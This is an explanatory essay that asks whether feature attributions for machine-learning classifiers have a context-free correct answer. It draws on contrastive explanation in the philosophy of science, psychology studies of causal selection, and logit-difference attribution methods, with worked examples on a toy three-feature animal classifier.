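# Do feature attributions have a context-free correct answer?

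## What a feature attribution is, and what a context-free one would be

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of an input to a predictive model, measuring how much that part contributed to a particular output. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the parts might be income, age and existing debt. When an image classifier labels a photograph "husky", they might be patches of pixels. Developers use attributions to debug models, and companies use them when legally required to name the factors behind a decision. The best-known tool, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The paper that introduced it had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). It is less clear whether a prediction has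 one correct attribution regardless of context, or whether scores can be correct only for a more precise question than "what mattered?"

### Models, features and logits

A predictive model is a function from inputs to outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, write the input as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), where each entry is a feature. The entries can be pixels in an image, columns in a table, or time steps in a recording. A feature can also be a group of these entries. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, build on a set of computer-drawn birds whose features are beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body. A network that receives raw pixels has no input called "wing", so the person explaining the network chooses to treat wings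 as a unit.

A classifier computes a raw score for every class it knows and picks the class with the highest. That raw score is the logit. To turn logits into probabilities, most networks apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. One consequence is that a class can gain probability without gaining any score of its own, simply because the scores of other classes have fallen. Attribution methods usually take the logit of one class as the output f(x) to explain, and many of them require the scores φ to satisfy

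φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is a reference input, such as an all-black image or the average customer. The scores then divide up a difference between two outputs, the actual one and the one at the reference.

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture with brighter pixels for higher scores. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave an early method for computing one. If the logit for a class were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would be the natural measure of that pixel's importance for the class. Real networks are not weighted sums, but near any given image a weighted sum approximates the logit, and its weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute values of these derivatives, using the largest across the colour channels at each pixel.

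Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to fall on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winning system had learned from marked object positions and theirs had not. The maps are a respectable way to find objects, but finding objects is a weaker test of whether the maps are accurate. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a perfectly accurate map would highlight the water and fail the test.

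### A classifier small enough to work by hand

Consider a classifier with three features, each either present (1) or absent (0): a muzzle M, blue eyes B and pointed ears P. It knows three classes, and its logits are

- husky = 3M + 2B + 2P
- shih-tzu = 3M
- cat = B + 2P

An image with all three features gets logits of 7 for husky, 3 for shih-tzu and 3 for cat. The classifier outputs "husky", and softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 96% for husky and a little under 2% for each of the others.

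If the reference is now an image with none of the three features, where every logit is 0, the husky logit has risen by 7. The muzzle adds 3, the blue eyes 2 and the pointed ears 2. Because the logit is a sum, each feature adds the same amount whichever others are already present, so the order in which they are added doesn't matter. The attribution is (3, 2, 2), with the muzzle ranked first.

The muzzle came out as the most important feature in a calculation that used the husky logit on its own, a blank starting image and a particular way of dividing up both animals and faces. Comparing husky with another class, starting from a different image or using a coarser set of labels can change the attributions.

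### Faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definition, that a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people.

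Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

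This definition assumes that the model has a reasoning process for the explanation to match, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask what such a process is and how to compare two of them. They find that researchers who use highlights as explanations assume that some parts of the input matter more than others to the model's reasoning, and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it. The animal classifier satisfies the independence condition exactly because its logits are sums, but large networks generally do not.

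People test attributions by altering the features with high scores and watching the output. The review *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts these tests by how they alter the input, which the tester must choose. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem", because each test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results vary across tasks and models. The advice to choose the faithful attribution is therefore sound, but it doesn't specify what the attribution has to be faithful to.

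### The everyday assumption

The textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* points out that people routinely pick one or two of an event's many causes and treat them as the whole explanation. They say, for example, that a team lost because its defence was weak. People have carried this habit over to models, and talk as if a prediction has a set of important features that a method either finds or misses.

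Good technical papers make this assumption too. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues write of the "true contribution" of each feature and score nine attribution methods by how close they come to it. For the bird images, the true contribution of the wings is the drop in the model's output when the wings are erased and the background behind them is filled in. The model's training data included birds with missing parts, so the altered picture is not unusual for it. For tables, the true contribution of a column is the change in output when its value goes down by one step on a scale of a hundred. The paper counts it as an advantage that this rule needs no outside baseline, but the rule still compares the row with a copy in which that value is one step lower. If the output depends on whether a value exceeds some threshold, and the value is well above it, lowering the value by one step changes nothing, while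 removing it entirely could change the output a great deal. Each rule gives a correct answer to the question that the rule itself defines.

Létoffé and colleagues go further and call SHAP's scores misleading. In one of their examples, a model has two features, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Holding feature 1 fixed guarantees that output, and holding feature 2 fixed does not, so on their definition feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. But SHAP gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1/4.

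This is because SHAP, as they define its scores, starts from the average output over all inputs, here 3/4, and tracks how that average changes as one learns the features in each possible order. Learning feature 1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1 if it comes first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if it comes second, so the two changes average to 0. Learning feature 2 raises the average by 1/2 if it comes first and leaves it unchanged if it comes second, so its score is 1/4.

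Létoffé and colleagues are right that reading the 0 as "feature 1 made no difference" is a serious mistake. But it doesn't follow that SHAP missed the important feature, because its scores correctly measure movements away from an average, while their notion of relevance correctly identifies what guarantees the output. Their repair keeps SHAP's way of dividing credit but replaces the value function, the rule that gives the model's output when only some features count as present. They note that each such rule produces its own set of scores. There may be excellent reasons to care more about guarantees than about averages, but these are reasons to prefer one question to another.

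### Three claims

Disagreement between methods is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods put the features in the same order. They conclude that asking which method is correct is "usually ill-posed". That conclusion can mean several things, and people often run three of them together:

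(a) An attribution is incomplete until one states its contrast, its reference input and its granularity.

(b) Once one has stated them, one answer is correct.

(c) Even then, more than one answer is defensible.

The contrast is the set of alternatives being compared, as in "husky rather than cat". Granularity is how specific the output and the features are. For example, the output could be "dog" or "husky", and a feature could be "eyes" or "blue eyes".

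Claim (a) contradicts the everyday assumption, and Sarpong and Commey defend something close to (a) when they write that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Claims (b) and (c) contradict each other, but (a) is compatible with either. Evidence that scores change with the reference input therefore supports (a) but does not help decide between (b) and (c), so it does not by itself mean that there is no right answer.

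Philosophers of science have argued over that step for explanations in general. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, reports that many of them hold (b), which is called invariantism. He cites James Woodward, for whom our interests decide which questions we ask but don't affect the correct answer once the question is complete. On this view, if someone asks why this aluminium conductor warped when conductors of other metals would not have, the one correct explanation concerns how the metals conduct heat and respond to it. *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* (2022) defends a form of invariantism, arguing that if what we explain is always a contrast, and contrasts come in types, then context has little further role. Wayne himself argues for a version of (c), called contextualism. He holds that two scientific communities with the same models and the same background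 theory may legitimately apply different standards of explanation, for example because one cares more about prediction and the other about intervention.

For the animal classifier, (b) looks safe. It is hard to dispute that the three features contribute (3, 2, 2) to the rise in the husky logit from the blank image. If the logit had contained a term that multiplied muzzle by blue eyes, those two features would have contributed part of the rise jointly, and someone would have had to decide how to split that part between them.

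It is also unclear when a question counts as complete. Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind an attribution, and only one of them, the reference input, also appears in (a). The others include what it means for a feature to be absent and which path to follow from the reference to the actual input. If such choices are part of the question, (b) becomes easy to defend, but the questions are then so detailed that they nearly determine their answers. If the choices are part of the answer, (c) becomes considerably more plausible.

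### Relative to a question, not to taste

Two people sit facing each other across a table with a cup and a plate between them. One sees the cup to the left of the plate, the other sees it to the right, and both are correct. "To the left of" needs a viewpoint. Once someone supplies one, the cup's position relative to the plate is a fact that a third person could check and that either of the two could get wrong.

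Many relative claims are harmless in this way. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* notes that temperature measurements are relative to a scale, but philosophers do not normally count this as relativism. The contested cases usually involve relativity to people, their beliefs or their cultures. According to claim (a), an attribution is more like a temperature reading, since it is relative to a class, an image and a level of detail, none of which is an opinion.

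People's interests do affect which comparison an attribution makes, but not the result of that comparison. *Human-friendly Explanations* describes a website that predicts house prices, where one visitor wants to know why a house costs more than their own and another wants to know why it costs more than the neighbourhood average. Similarly, once the blank image is chosen as the comparison, (2, 3, 2) is a wrong division of the husky logit, even if someone would like the eyes to come first.

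Listing every factor, as the chapter recommends for debugging and for legal duties of disclosure, does not make an attribution context-free either. The list (3, 2, 2) includes every feature of the animal classifier, but each value is still relative to a blank image.

Even under (c), not just anything counts as an explanation. Wayne thinks a discipline's aims affect what counts, but he rejects Bas van Fraassen's unrestricted contextualism, under which the positions of the planets could explain why a piece of aluminium warped.

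## Contrast sets in the philosophy of explanation

Van Fraassen's unrestricted contextualism grew out of a theory of why-questions, much of which is useful even to people who doubt the contextualism. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A theory of explanation therefore has to begin with how why-questions work, and in particular with how the same words can express different questions.

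### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

Van Fraassen divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact that needs explaining, for example that a conductor in a power station is warped. The contrast class, also called a contrast set, contains the topic and the alternatives to it that the asker has in view. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason would count as an answer. He writes the question as

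Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation.

The words "Why is this conductor warped?" give only the topic of the question. The asker may want to know why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than straight. They may be looking for the events that led to the warping, such as someone closing a switch by mistake. If they already know those events, they may want the standing condition that allowed those events to warp the conductor, such as a strong magnetic field. Or they may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the warping serves a function in the power station, and want to know what that function is. The two contrasts and three kinds of reason combine to give six possible questions.

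When the contrast changes, the kind of reason often changes too. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear may be satisfied to hear that Eve offered him an apple, but someone who asks why he ate it rather than refusing it probably wants to know his motives.

An answer to a why-question has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A", where X is the contrast set. Anyone who gives this answer is committed to P being true, the other members of X being false, and A being true and relevant. A question therefore has no correct answer if P is false or another member of X is true. For example, nobody can explain why Peter rather than Paul has a disease if both of them have it, or why a picture shows a husky rather than a dog, since a husky is a dog.

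Van Fraassen judges an answer partly by how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from its rivals, setting aside the knowledge that the topic occurred. In his example, the contrast class contains ten outcomes with a probability of 0.099 each and 990 others that share the remaining 0.01. After the answer, one of the ten has a probability of 0.090 and every other outcome in the contrast class has about 0.00001. The favoured outcome is slightly less likely than before, because most of the probability has moved outside the contrast class, but it is now far more likely than any of its rivals. Similarly, a feature in a classifier can lower the probability of "husky" and still favour "husky" over "cat", if it favours a third class even more.

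The theory's relevance relation is controversial because critics find it too permissive. The contrast class is much easier to accept, and even traditional theories can accommodate it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

For feature attributions, the relevance relation R is fairly narrow because only features can appear in the answer, but it still leaves some choice. One way to describe Létoffé and colleagues' objection to SHAP is that they want a different relevance relation, based on guarantees rather than averages.

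### Lipton's difference condition

Even when the contrast is clear, an explainer needs a rule for choosing among the topic's many causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. The history of not-Q is whatever actually led to Q not happening.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, builds a formal model of explanation on this condition and illustrates it with an image classifier that correctly labels a picture "crow". An ordinary attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But someone who asks why the classifier chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Magpies also have beaks, feathers, wings and feet, so the difference condition excludes those features. The explanation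 is left with the differences in colour, since magpies are partly white, and wingspan.

The condition has the same effect on the animal classifier with three features. The muzzle ranked first for the husky logit alone, but it adds just as much to the shih-tzu logit, so it can't explain why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu".

How much the condition shortens an explanation depends on how similar the alternatives are. Miller expects people to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie more often than they ask why it is a crow rather than an emu, and similar alternatives usually differ in only a few respects. In a small causal graph that Miller draws, a full attribution would have to cover 25 causes, but a change in one input accounts for the difference between the actual case and the contrast case.

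The phrase "corresponding event" distinguishes Lipton's test from an earlier one by David Lewis, who proposed citing an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, had Q happened. Lewis explained why he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, by saying that Monash University had invited him. The invitation passes his test because it would presumably have played no part in his going to Oxford instead. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation would be a corresponding event.

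Lipton's condition is harder to apply when causes come in degrees. In the animal classifier, blue eyes add 2 to the husky logit and 1 to the cat logit, so their effect on the husky logit has a counterpart on the cat's side that is only half as large. Lipton wrote the condition for events that either happen or don't, and it leaves open how to treat the remaining 1 logit.

Dennis Temple argued that contrastive questions need no special treatment, because "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that an answer to the ordinary question would have to explain both P and not-Q in full. For a barn that burned down, this would mean mentioning the oxygen in the air and explaining why other barns don't usually burn down. Lipton seems right that the asker wants much less than this, although the longer answer could presumably include everything in the contrastive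 one.

So far the alternatives have been things that did not happen. The magpie is a foil, an output that the classifier could have given for the same picture but did not. A question can also contrast two things that both happened, such as why one leaf is blue while another is yellow. Petri Ylikoski calls the second leaf a surrogate, because it stands in for a claim about what the first leaf might have been. Miller writes the two forms as "Why P rather than Q?" and "Why P but Q?" A rejected loan applicant might ask why the bank's model rejected them rather than accepting them, or why it rejected them but accepted their neighbour. In an attribution, the alternative output is the foil, and the reference input is roughly the surrogate.

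The choice of surrogate can change the answer. In an example from Germund Hesslow, a barn catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen, dry hay and the lack of sprinklers all contributed, but most barns contain oxygen and dry hay and have no sprinklers, so the cigarette explains why this barn burned and others didn't. If one compares the barn only with barns where someone dropped a lit cigarette and nothing burned, the cigarette no longer explains the difference. The explanation might then be that the other barns had sprinklers.

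### Schaffer's four-place relation

Causes have alternatives as well as effects. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, argues that causal claims have the form

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

where c and e are the actual cause and effect, and c* and e* are alternatives to them. As a rough test, the claim is true if e* would have happened had c* happened.

Christopher Hitchcock's example of a train switch shows why both contrasts are needed. The switch has three settings. "Broken" sends the train down a broken track, where it derails. "Local" gets the train to the station slowly, and "express" gets it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive slowly. Did setting the switch to local cause them to arrive?

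| Alternative setting | Did local cause them to arrive rather than derail? | Did local cause them to arrive slowly rather than quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Yes: on broken, they would have derailed | No: on broken, they would not have arrived quickly |
| Express | No: on express, they would also have arrived | Yes: on express, they would have arrived quickly |

Setting the switch to the local track rather than the broken one explains why the passengers arrived, while setting it to local rather than express explains only why they arrived slowly. Someone who expected a derailment could truthfully say that the setting caused the passengers to arrive, but someone who had never considered the broken track, and was wondering why the switch wasn't on express, would be right to deny it. They don't disagree about what happened, since there was only one setting of the switch and one arrival.

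Speakers often indicate the contrast by stressing a word. Socrates' drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, since he would have survived a cup of wine. His drinking hemlock *at dusk* did not cause his death, since hemlock at dawn would have killed him too.

The choice of alternative can also reverse the direction of an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes another of Hitchcock's examples, in which Jane smokes moderately and develops lung cancer. Moderate smoking promotes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but helps prevent it compared with heavy smoking. Hitchcock concludes that moderate smoking has no causal relevance to lung cancer until one specifies the alternative. An attribution score could similarly change from positive to negative when the alternative changes.

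Whether Jane would have developed cancer if she had not smoked moderately depends on what she would have done instead, since she could have smoked heavily or not at all. Schaffer makes the same point about the supposition that John had not kissed Mary. Depending on which word the speaker stresses, listeners imagine someone else kissing Mary, John shaking her hand, or John kissing somebody else. Defenders of the usual two-place view reply that one need only ask the question about Jane, but it has a definite answer only because people naturally assume that the alternative is not smoking at all.

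Causal chains also give a reason to assign contrasts to both causes and effects. When one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third, the second domino's fall is an effect in the first step and a cause in the next. If only effects had contrasts, that fall would have a contrast in the first step but not in the next, so the two steps would not link into a chain.

Schaffer admits he doesn't know how listeners work out both contrasts from an ordinary question. If a king has eaten soup and died, and people ask whether the two are connected, nobody has mentioned what else he might have eaten or what else might have happened to him. This is a problem for a theory of everyday language, but developers of attribution methods can avoid it by stating both alternatives.

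McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, gives a reason to state the contrast when asking for an explanation. A bank's AI system rejects an applicant, and the bank explains that the applicant's employment contract is too short. However, the system learned from biased data and would have rejected the applicant anyway because of their ethnicity. If the applicant asks why the system rejected them rather than accepting them, the contract's length is not an adequate answer, because a longer contract would not have changed the decision. McDonnell suggests that asking the question this way could reveal the discrimination.

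It might, but ethnicity fails the same test, because an applicant of another ethnicity with the same short contract would also have been turned down. The applicant is accepted only if both features change, so the test identifies the pair but doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between them.

### The forest fire

Lightning strikes a forest and starts a fire. The rangers say the lightning caused it and don't mention the oxygen in the air, although there would have been no fire without it. Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus watching the same fire. One of them says it happened because the planet's atmosphere is full of oxygen.

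Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for this singling out of one or two causes, and they call the remaining factors background conditions. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a more realistic example, in which an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while the World Food Authority blames the government's failure to build up food reserves and treats the drought as a mere condition.

John Stuart Mill thought that people select among causes capriciously, and Lewis declined to theorise about what he called "invidious discrimination" among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view is that this selection has no objective basis.

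Schaffer thinks that selection is more orderly than this. The rangers take the oxygen for granted and are in effect asking what ignited it. The Venusians can easily imagine an atmosphere without oxygen, and are in effect asking what the lightning ignited. The presence of oxygen rather than its absence did cause there to be a fire rather than no fire, but only the Venusians have an atmosphere without oxygen in mind as an alternative. The two groups differ in the alternatives they consider, and one can predict from those alternatives what each group will call the cause.

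This explains why the rangers don't mention oxygen, but it explains less well why they would deny that oxygen caused the fire. If they have no alternative to oxygen in mind, it is unclear what they are denying, and Schaffer concedes that he has no suitable false claim to offer. Contextualists and invariantists also disagree about whether the denial is true when the rangers make it or rejects a claim that is true but unhelpful.

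Models depend on background conditions, as fires depend on oxygen. If every photograph that a classifier receives was taken in daylight, daylight may be essential to its outputs, but an attribution that compares one such photograph with another will give daylight no credit.

### How people select causes

Psychologists have found that people select causes in fairly regular ways. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews experiments in which two factors contribute to an outcome and one of them is abnormal, meaning it is rare or breaks a rule. In one story, a secretary keeps pens on a desk. Administrative staff may take them but faculty members may not. One person from each group takes a pen, and the secretary then cannot write down an important message. Participants rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agree that each person caused the problem. They give the faculty member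 the higher rating, even though the problem would not have arisen unless both people had taken pens.

This effect, called abnormal inflation, occurs in conjunctive structures, where the outcome requires both factors. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted that the effect would reverse in disjunctive structures, where either factor is enough. Two studies confirmed that when both factors are present in a disjunctive structure, people give the abnormal one a lower rating, which is called abnormal deflation.

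The prediction came from a measure of causal strength that combines how necessary a factor was with how sufficient it was:

strength of C = P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S

Here N is the probability that the outcome would not have happened if C had been removed, and S is the probability that adding C would produce the outcome. The rarer C is, the more weight its necessity receives.

Suppose that lightning is present 10% of the time and dry leaves 90% of the time, independently of each other, and that a fire needs both. Removing either one would have prevented the fire, so N is 1 for each. Adding lightning starts a fire whenever the leaves are dry, so its S is 0.9, while the S for dry leaves is 0.1. The strengths are

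- lightning: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- dry leaves: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If either factor could start a fire on its own, removing one when both were present would make no difference, so N would be 0 for each. Adding either one would always be enough, so S would be 1. The strengths would then be 0.1 for lightning and 0.9 for dry leaves, which reverses the order.

In a conjunctive structure, the measure gives C a strength of 1 − P(C) × (1 − P(A)), where A is the other factor. It therefore also predicts, less obviously, that making C rarer raises C's strength by more when A is rare as well. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, correspondingly found that breaking a rule increased an agent's causal rating by more when the other agent had also broken one.

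Similar effects appear without human agents. Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard showed participants animations in which two moving balls could knock a third through a gate, unless barriers stopped them. When both balls got past and both were needed, participants overwhelmingly chose the ball that the barriers usually stopped as the better explanation. When either ball would have been enough, they chose the one that usually got through.

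But the measure failed in one case, when both balls were needed and the barriers stopped both. It predicted that people would cite the ball that was usually stopped, but they split evenly between the two. *Normal Causes for Normal Effects* argues more broadly that theories based on abnormality fail when the effect is normal.

In another experiment that Woodward describes, a player wins by drawing at least two coloured balls from three urns. Of every twenty balls, one is coloured in the first urn, ten in the second and nineteen in the third. When the player draws a coloured ball from all three, participants rate the draw from the second urn highest, so people do not simply pick the rarest event. According to Woodward, this is because the most likely winning pair comes from the second and third urns, and the draw from the second is the less likely of the two. When the player instead draws a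 black ball from the third urn and coloured balls from the other two, participants favour the draw from the first.

These experiments varied how common or permissible the causes were, not the contrast in the question, so they support Schaffer's account only indirectly. Abnormal inflation fits the idea that people compare what happened with what normally happens. Abnormal deflation fits it less well, because the common cause is already present in the normal case, so the comparison gives no reason to select it. An experiment by Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick, which Woodward cites, gives somewhat better support. They found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it is always present, as oxygen nearly always is on Earth.

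Woodward thinks people's selections often serve a purpose. One possible purpose is to find the best place to intervene. If dry leaves are almost always around, someone who wants a fire should bring a match. If a common disease and a rare one are each fatal, someone who wants to prevent deaths should usually start with the common one. Both recommendations match what people select.

The cause people select may also not be the most useful one for a given purpose. A malnourished person may die of any of a large number of infections. Doctors who fill in death certificates will probably name the infection, which also scores higher on the measure of causal strength because each particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. But better nutrition would protect the person against all of the infections, so a public health researcher may well name malnutrition. Woodward thinks there is much to be said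 for the researcher's choice, even if most people would not make it. Someone could give either answer without being mistaken about how the person died, and which answer is more useful depends on what they intend to do with it.

### Which explanations users prefer

Miller's work encouraged many AI researchers to treat contrastive and selective explanations as the human-friendly kind. To test this view, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, surveyed 698 people in the United States in 2022. Each participant read one of six stories about an AI decision, then ranked six explanations of it. The stories involved a refused loan, a good or bad medical result, a good or bad set of film recommendations, or a warning of a late arrival.

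For the loan, one explanation listed all the factors, including the applicant's good credit score and lack of income. According to a counterfactual explanation, the applicant could have had the loan with a job and an income above $40,000. One contrastive explanation compared the applicant with a successful customer, and another with their own successful application two years earlier. The remaining two, one brief and one detailed, compared the applicant with a similar customer whom the bank had also refused.

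Across all the stories, participants rated the complete list highest for understanding, trust, usefulness, sufficiency of detail and general preference, although they found it harder to pick out the important information in it. For the refused loan, however, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful customer were the most popular. The comparison with an earlier journey did about as well as the complete list for the late arrival, and so did the comparison with a healthier patient for the bad medical result.

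The study is good evidence against giving everyone a short contrastive explanation by default. It is weaker evidence about contrast itself, because all the contrastive explanations were short and the complete list was long. Participants who preferred the list may have wanted more information, and a longer contrastive explanation might have satisfied them. All the participants were also rating explanations of invented decisions, so the results concern which explanations people like, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

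The written comments are more informative about contrasts. Of the 77 participants who mentioned comparisons, 13 disliked all of them and 14 disliked being compared with other people, while 17 liked being compared with someone typical or similar. The counterfactual explanation and the two contrastive ones had the same foil, since all three explained why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. But they compared the applicant with either a hypothetical self, a past self or another customer, and participants cared which comparison was used.

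## Contrasts between outputs in attribution methods

When a loan applicant asks why the bank refused them, the obvious foil, or alternative outcome, is acceptance. A classifier with hundreds of classes has hundreds of possible foils, and an attribution method can handle them only if someone first expresses the question as a single number. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, call the rule that produces this number the explanation target function. To explain why a model chose one class rather than another, a developer can subtract the second class's logit from the first's and attribute the difference, instead of attributing the first logit alone.

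### Subtracting one logit from another

For the animal classifier, the differences are

- husky − shih-tzu = 2B + 2P
- husky − cat = 3M + B

For the earlier image with all three features, compared with the blank image, the scores for muzzle, blue eyes and pointed ears are (0, 2, 2) for "husky rather than shih-tzu" and (3, 1, 0) for "husky rather than cat". Each set adds up to 4, because the output for husky is 7 and the outputs for shih-tzu and cat are both 3. But the muzzle scores zero when the foil is shih-tzu, and the pointed ears score zero when it is cat.

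Subtraction also settles the case that Lipton's difference condition left open, by giving blue eyes a score of 1 when the foil is cat.

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that softmax gives the two classes. If the logit for husky is 4 higher than the logit for cat, husky is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as cat.

For many methods, including Shapley values, subtracting one logit from another and attributing the difference gives the same scores as attributing each logit separately and then subtracting the scores. The order matters for the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which use absolute values. If brightening a pixel raises one logit by 5 and lowers the other by 5, the pixel scores 5 on both maps, so subtracting one map from the other gives 0, while subtracting the logits first gives 10.

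In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) argue that the logit of a single class is not enough to explain a classification. Suppose we add 5 to the coefficient of pointed ears in all three of the animal classifier's logits. The image's logits change from 7, 3 and 3 to 12, 8 and 8, but softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as before, for this image and every other. Yet the attribution for the husky logit changes from (3, 2, 2) to (3, 2, 7), which makes pointed ears the most important feature. The scores for "husky rather than cat" are still (3, 1, 0).

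The logits have changed, so their attributions should change too, which might matter to someone studying the network's internal arithmetic. But two models that give the same probabilities for every possible image make the same predictions, and it would be odd to explain those predictions differently.

Subtraction loses some information. A score of 0 for the muzzle can mean that it contributes nothing to either logit or that it contributes equally to both. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in a system based on formal logic rather than scores. Its explanations have a part for each side of the contrast and another for what the two sides share. When the contrast is between cats and dogs, the shared part can include being unable to fly, because that distinguishes both from crows.

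Attributions based on a single class's score can fail to distinguish between two objects in an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from a class's score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), LRP produced almost the same map for "zebra" as for "African elephant" in a picture of both animals. Contrastive versions of LRP highlighted only the zebra for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar contrastive version of Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heat map from a network's internal activations.

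### The foil inside a probability

A method can contain a foil even if nobody names one. If y_s is the logit of class s and p_s its probability, the log-probability of class A is

log p_A = y_A − log Σ_s exp(y_s)

and its gradient, which collects its derivatives with respect to the features, is

∇ log p_A = ∇y_A − Σ_s p_s ∇y_s

The last term is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Explaining A's probability therefore contrasts A with every class, whereas explaining A's logit leaves the other classes out.

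The average includes A itself. Taking A out of the sum gives

∇ log p_A = (1 − p_A) × (∇y_A − Σ_{s≠A} α_s ∇y_s)

where α_s is class s's share of the probability that A does not have. Wang and Wang call the expression in the second bracket the weighted contrast, and they show that many gradient-based methods produce it, up to a scaling factor, when applied to probabilities.

In the animal classifier, the derivative of a logit with respect to a feature is just that feature's coefficient. Shih-tzu and cat are equally probable for the image with all three features, so each gets a weight of ½:

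| What the scores explain | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Husky rather than shih-tzu | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Husky rather than cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky rather than the others, weighted by probability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The weights depend on the image. If an image has a muzzle but no blue eyes or pointed ears, husky and shih-tzu each get a logit of 3 and cat gets 0. Shih-tzu now has about 95% of the probability not assigned to husky, and the weighted contrast becomes roughly (0.1, 2.0, 1.9). The settings are the same, but the weighted contrast is now almost the same as the contrast for "why husky rather than shih-tzu?"

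Wang and Wang compare this approach with two simpler ones. Mean contrast subtracts the unweighted average of the other classes. With 200 bird species, this barely changed the heat maps, because the other species largely cancelled each other out. Max contrast subtracts only the most probable other class, so the maps for the two most probable classes are exact negatives of each other and the third class has no influence on them. In the animal classifier, shih-tzu and cat are tied, so max contrast would return either (0, 2, 2) or (3, 1, 0), depending on which one it subtracted.

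These complications don't arise when there are only two classes. A yes-or-no classifier often has a single logit, which plays the same role as the difference between a "yes" logit and a "no" logit. If a bank's model can only accept or reject applicants, an attribution for acceptance is therefore already a contrast with rejection.

With more classes, developers can easily explain a different output than they intended. According to Wang and Wang, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual one, was meant to explain probabilities. But classifiers written in PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step, so standard tools often apply the method to logits. Two teams could therefore report Integrated Gradients scores for the same image and network when one team is explaining a probability and the other a logit.

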